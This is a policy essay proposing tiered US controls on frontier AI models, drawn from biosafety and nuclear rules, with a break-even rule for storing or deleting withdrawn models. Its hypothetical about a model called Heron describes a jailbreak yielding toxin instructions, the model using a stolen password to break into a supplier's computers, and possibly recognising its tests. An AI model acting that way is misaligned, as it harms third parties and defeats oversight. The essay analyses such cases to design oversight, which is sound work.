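US laboratories use four biosafety levels, set out in guidance from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. At level 1, staff can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they wear suits with their own air supply or use sealed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the germ. A laboratory can test ordinary blood samples for HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large, concentrated quantities calls for level 3. An AI model might likewise need stricter precautions when researchers let it run code than when they only question it.

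The select agent rules are law, unlike biosafety levels, which are mostly advice. The rules cover about 60 germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, for at most three years at a time, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory of its long-term stocks and report any theft or loss immediately.

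Before a laboratory can send a select agent elsewhere, the government must approve the transfer, and the recipient must normally be registered for that agent. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample generally has seven days to transfer it to a registered laboratory or destroy it. If officials suspend a laboratory's registration, staff must immediately stop using the material, secure it and follow instructions on what to do with it. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal, and the material stays locked up during the appeal.

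Under the rules, the government can exempt a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease. The same approach would suit derivatives of AI models. A derivative with its dangerous skills removed could be exempt unless further training brought them back.

A strict scheme can still fail if the test for relaxing it is weak. In 2015 the US military discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax for years. Staff believed radiation had killed the spores, and their checks missed the survivors. Nearly 200 laboratories had received material from these batches, directly or through others.

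### Nuclear hazard categories

The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the serious effects of an accident could reach. The effects would stay close to the accident in category 3, could reach much of the site in category 2, and could extend beyond the site in category 1. For most facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material they hold. Under the department's 1992 standard, which it has since revised, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in category 3 and 900 grams put it in category 2.

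Analysts ignore safety equipment when they assign the category, so an operator can't lower it by installing better filters. AI models could be graded the same way, by what they can do with their refusals and filters removed. Safeguards would then affect decisions about who may use a model, but not the grade for how dangerous it would be to lose.

The operator also has to write a safety analysis, have the department approve it, and update it every year. If the operator discovers that the analysis may be inadequate, it must put the facility in a safe condition and notify the department, even if nobody has proved that an accident is likely. It has to submit an evaluation before it lifts any restrictions it imposed.

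Grading an AI model is harder because nobody can weigh a dangerous ability, and tests can miss it.

### The November framework and its examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short document from November 2026, proposes grading AI models in much the same way. It names no author or issuing body and has no legal force. It reads like a political platform, with an introduction that appeals to the country's courage. It is separate from Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's six-part framework, published on October 7 and described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

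Under the November proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners with full access to facilities and models would work inside the leading companies and check whether the safeguards match each model's risk. The examiners would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

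The case for resident examiners is strong because, as Brundage (2026) argues, outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors hired by the companies have a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. A panel advising the state's governor suggested in November that officials consider assigning auditors to companies.

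But examiners also have to make sure that the problems they find get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them quickly enough. The November framework gives examiners access, but it doesn't specify who could order a company to withdraw a model, where the weights would go, or how the company could appeal.

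The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* objects to mandatory standards of this kind and prefers NIST's usual voluntary guidance, which the agency writes with industry and keeps revising. That flexibility would help with the hazard levels, since tests for AI models go out of date quickly, but much less when a company doesn't want to withdraw a profitable model.

### An illustrative scheme

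The table below shows one way to fill these gaps. It is an illustration and not an existing or proposed law.

| Tier | Trigger | Permitted use | Holder | Who decides | Review | Test for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | No serious hazard, or safeguards that hold | Anyone | Developer | Developer, after outside tests | Yearly | – |
| Restricted operation | Serious hazard, and some users can get past the safeguards | Approved users | Developer | Regulator | 6 months | Outside testers can't get past the new safeguards |
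| Research only | Harmful unauthorized action, or no adequate safeguards | Named researchers on isolated machines | Developer, with resident examiners | Regulator | 3 months | Cause found, and the repaired model passes repeated tests |
| Cold storage | No safe way, or no further need, to run it | None | Escrow agent, with a split key | Independent panel | 12 months | Panel approves a particular study and the place to run it |
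| Deletion | Storage isn't secure, or the panel doesn't renew it | None | Nobody | Independent panel, after a court hearing | – | Not possible |

The developer could move a model to a stricter tier at any time without permission, except that it couldn't delete one on its own. Only the body in the "who decides" column for the model's current tier could relax the controls. A company could then act quickly when it is worried, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model, but couldn't decide for itself that its repairs were good enough.

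The regulator could also suspend any model for 14 days in an emergency. A judge could extend the order; otherwise, the model would return to its previous tier.

Tiers control how people use a model, but a separate requirement should set how well its holder must protect the weights, because a model that only approved customers can use may be as valuable to a thief as one in cold storage. Both could therefore need the same RAND security level.

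### One model in the scheme

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron to the general public. On a Monday, a university researcher reports that a jailbreak made Heron produce what look like working instructions for a dangerous toxin. The regulator's staff reproduce the result that afternoon and issue an emergency order. The company stops serving the model within the hour and preserves all its files as evidence.

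On Wednesday the regulator sends the company its written reasons and publishes a summary that leaves out the dangerous details. The company appeals the next day, arguing that an open-weight model gives the same instructions. The judge keeps the order in place but lets hospitals that already depend on Heron use a version with its chemistry functions switched off.

By the following Tuesday, government chemists have tried the instructions in a secure laboratory and found that an essential step doesn't work, so the alarm was mistaken. The regulator lifts the order that day and publishes the error, and the researcher who raised the alarm faces no penalty. If Heron brings in $2 million a day, eight days offline have cost the company up to $16 million. Deleting the model on that first Monday would have cost far more and been irreversible.

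A few months later, an examiner at the company sees in the logs that Heron used a stolen password to enter a supplier's computers during an internal coding task. This time there is nothing to dispute, and the company moves Heron to the research tier that evening. Researchers trace the behavior to rewards in the last stage of its training. The company retrains an earlier checkpoint, and the new version completes 500 similar tasks without a violation.

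That is a good result, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is still compatible with a violation in roughly one of every 170 such tasks. The new version may also have recognized some of the tests. The regulator therefore lets only approved customers use it at first. The old version goes into cold storage, and a year later the panel has to decide whether to keep it.

### A break-even rule

The panel could keep the model for another year if the value of doing so, after storage costs, is greater than the expected harm, q × m × H. In this formula, q is the chance that the model escapes or is stolen that year, H is the harm that would follow, and m is the share of that harm that equivalent models wouldn't cause anyway.

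Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and m is 0.2, because other models would probably cause four-fifths of it even if this one stayed contained. An escape would then add $20 billion of harm. If q is 1%, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If q is 0.1%, it is $20 million.

Now suppose that research on the stored model is worth $50 million a year. The expected loss equals that benefit at a probability of 0.25%, so the panel should delete the model above that level and keep it below. At 1%, for example, the expected loss is four times the benefit, while at 0.1% the benefit is two and a half times the expected loss.

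The numbers also change with time. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier, so a model with no equivalent today may have several by its first annual review. If m falls to 0.05, the expected loss at q = 1% falls to $50 million, equal to the value of the research. But that value may fall too, because researchers could study one of the newer models instead. Because deletion can be postponed but not undone, the panel should also count the research value it would lose in later years by deleting the model now. If it expects the risk to drop soon, it may be right to keep the model through one year in which the expected loss exceeds the value of the research.

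### Why critics distrust the sum

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk and recommends examining the assumptions behind them and the actual paths to disaster. The article is skeptical of many predictions of AI catastrophe, but its criticism applies equally to a calculation that favors keeping a model.

Experience would hardly help the panel tell the two values of q apart. If ten vaults each operated for ten years, the chance of no thefts would be about 90% at a true risk of 0.1% per vault per year, and about 37% at a risk of 1%. A century of combined experience without a theft would therefore be weak evidence about q, on which the decision depends, and the possibility of undetected thefts would make it weaker.

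The value of H is even less certain. If there is a 1% chance that the harm would be $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the average harm roughly doubles, to $199 billion. The result then depends heavily on an event that nobody has observed. Some people would also refuse to put a price on such an event, especially if it could kill millions. A single total also doesn't show that the developer may receive most of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk.

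The rule still helps show what people disagree about. If two panel members differ over q, they can hire people to try to break into the vault. If they differ over m, they can test the latest open-weight models on the same dangerous task. The panel can rely on the rule's answer when it is the same for every plausible set of numbers. Here it isn't, so the panel needs a default for doubtful cases.

### Triggers, speed and reasons

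Several proposals define danger by the harm a model might do. *The Frontier Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so it could apply to a withdrawn model. A draft bill by Anthropic has the same two thresholds, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

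Nobody can measure damage that hasn't happened, so these thresholds are less precise than they look. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether a model that finds software flaws will cause $1 billion in losses. A trigger works better if it refers to something people can already observe, such as a test result that a second team has repeated or an unauthorized entry into someone's computers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while assessment methods stayed secret. A regulator could likewise publish the score that triggers a restriction and keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train for them.

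The proposals differ more sharply on emergency powers. California's panel wants state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would also have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

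Having a judge decide better protects a company from an administration that wants to punish it, a reasonable concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But a judge may need days to understand the evidence, and a model that is breaking into other computers can do a lot of harm in that time. The select agent rules let officials act first and hear the appeal afterwards. Letting officials issue a 14-day order that only a judge can extend would keep most of that speed, though they could still abuse it for those two weeks.

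An order will work only if the company can carry it out. California's panel would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down.

Officials should give their reasons quickly, because a company will struggle to appeal if it doesn't know what it has to disprove. The White House's secret review falls well short of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. Some details of a dangerous test should stay secret, but the threshold, the decision and the date of the next review rarely need to.

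### What happens when time runs out

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026. The bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model.

Leaving a model unrestricted when officials fail to act is a sensible default for a new model with no known danger, because otherwise an understaffed agency could ban it by doing nothing. It would be a bad default for a model that has already attacked someone, since a developer could get it back by delaying the review. The default should therefore depend on how much officials have already established. An emergency order should lapse, because nobody has yet tested the evidence properly. A restriction that has survived a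 hearing should continue until the model passes its test. Cold storage should end in deletion unless the panel votes to renew it, as with an international custodian.

This last default would mean deleting a model when the break-even rule leaves the decision in doubt. That is the cautious choice for the public, though it will sometimes destroy a model that researchers could have kept safely.

A model stored for a long term also needs a supervisor that will still exist when the term ends. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call describes legislation with the same budget, plus licensing fees, that would end CAISI's authorities three years after taking effect. A stored model could easily outlast its regulator,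 although Congress often renews expiring programs, and an end date forces it to check whether this one works. The law should name a successor, and a prepaid fund would keep the storage facility open during a budget dispute.

### People who report a danger

The scheme depends on people reporting problems, often against their employer's interests. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October and that one of them believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That employee's explanation is one side of an employment dispute, but even an unproven claim of this kind can discourage other employees from speaking up.

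California's panel would extend existing protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. This is particularly useful for custody because a contractor may maintain the backups, and a former engineer may be the only person who remembers an old checkpoint. The panel would also cut the deadline for companies to report critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

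Companies also need protection, in a narrower sense. A developer that reports its own dangerous model may immediately lose income it would have kept by staying silent. The law can't prevent that loss without leaving the model on the market, but it can fine developers that stay silent. The office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A regulator could reserve the largest penalties for companies that conceal a danger and impose none for an honest report that turns out to be wrong.

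### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Besides worrying that the least careful developers would set the pace, Anthropic argued that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. These are serious reasons, and uncertain tests are a problem for any graded scheme. But the pledge was most likely to require a sacrifice from Anthropic when it faced competition, so a promise that depends on having a comfortable lead is much weaker than the original.

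Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding pledge. But Anthropic chose both the reason and the length, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a finished model.

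Its competitors may be less willing to wait. Jackson argues that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns because they are trying to catch up. A law that imposed the same tiers on every American developer would weaken this pressure, and Amodei now wants the government to have authority to block unsafe models. Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the same argument about competition would still apply between countries.

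For now, the main national agreement among US developers is an accord several chief executives signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as internal and external audits. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) ask that the government set binding standards instead. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AP expects them to struggle to regulate AI, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

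In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress. They report that Trahan is reworking the Frontier Act to override only weaker state laws. Under that version, California could adopt and keep its panel's shutdown power. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which a state would rely on to know when to use that power.
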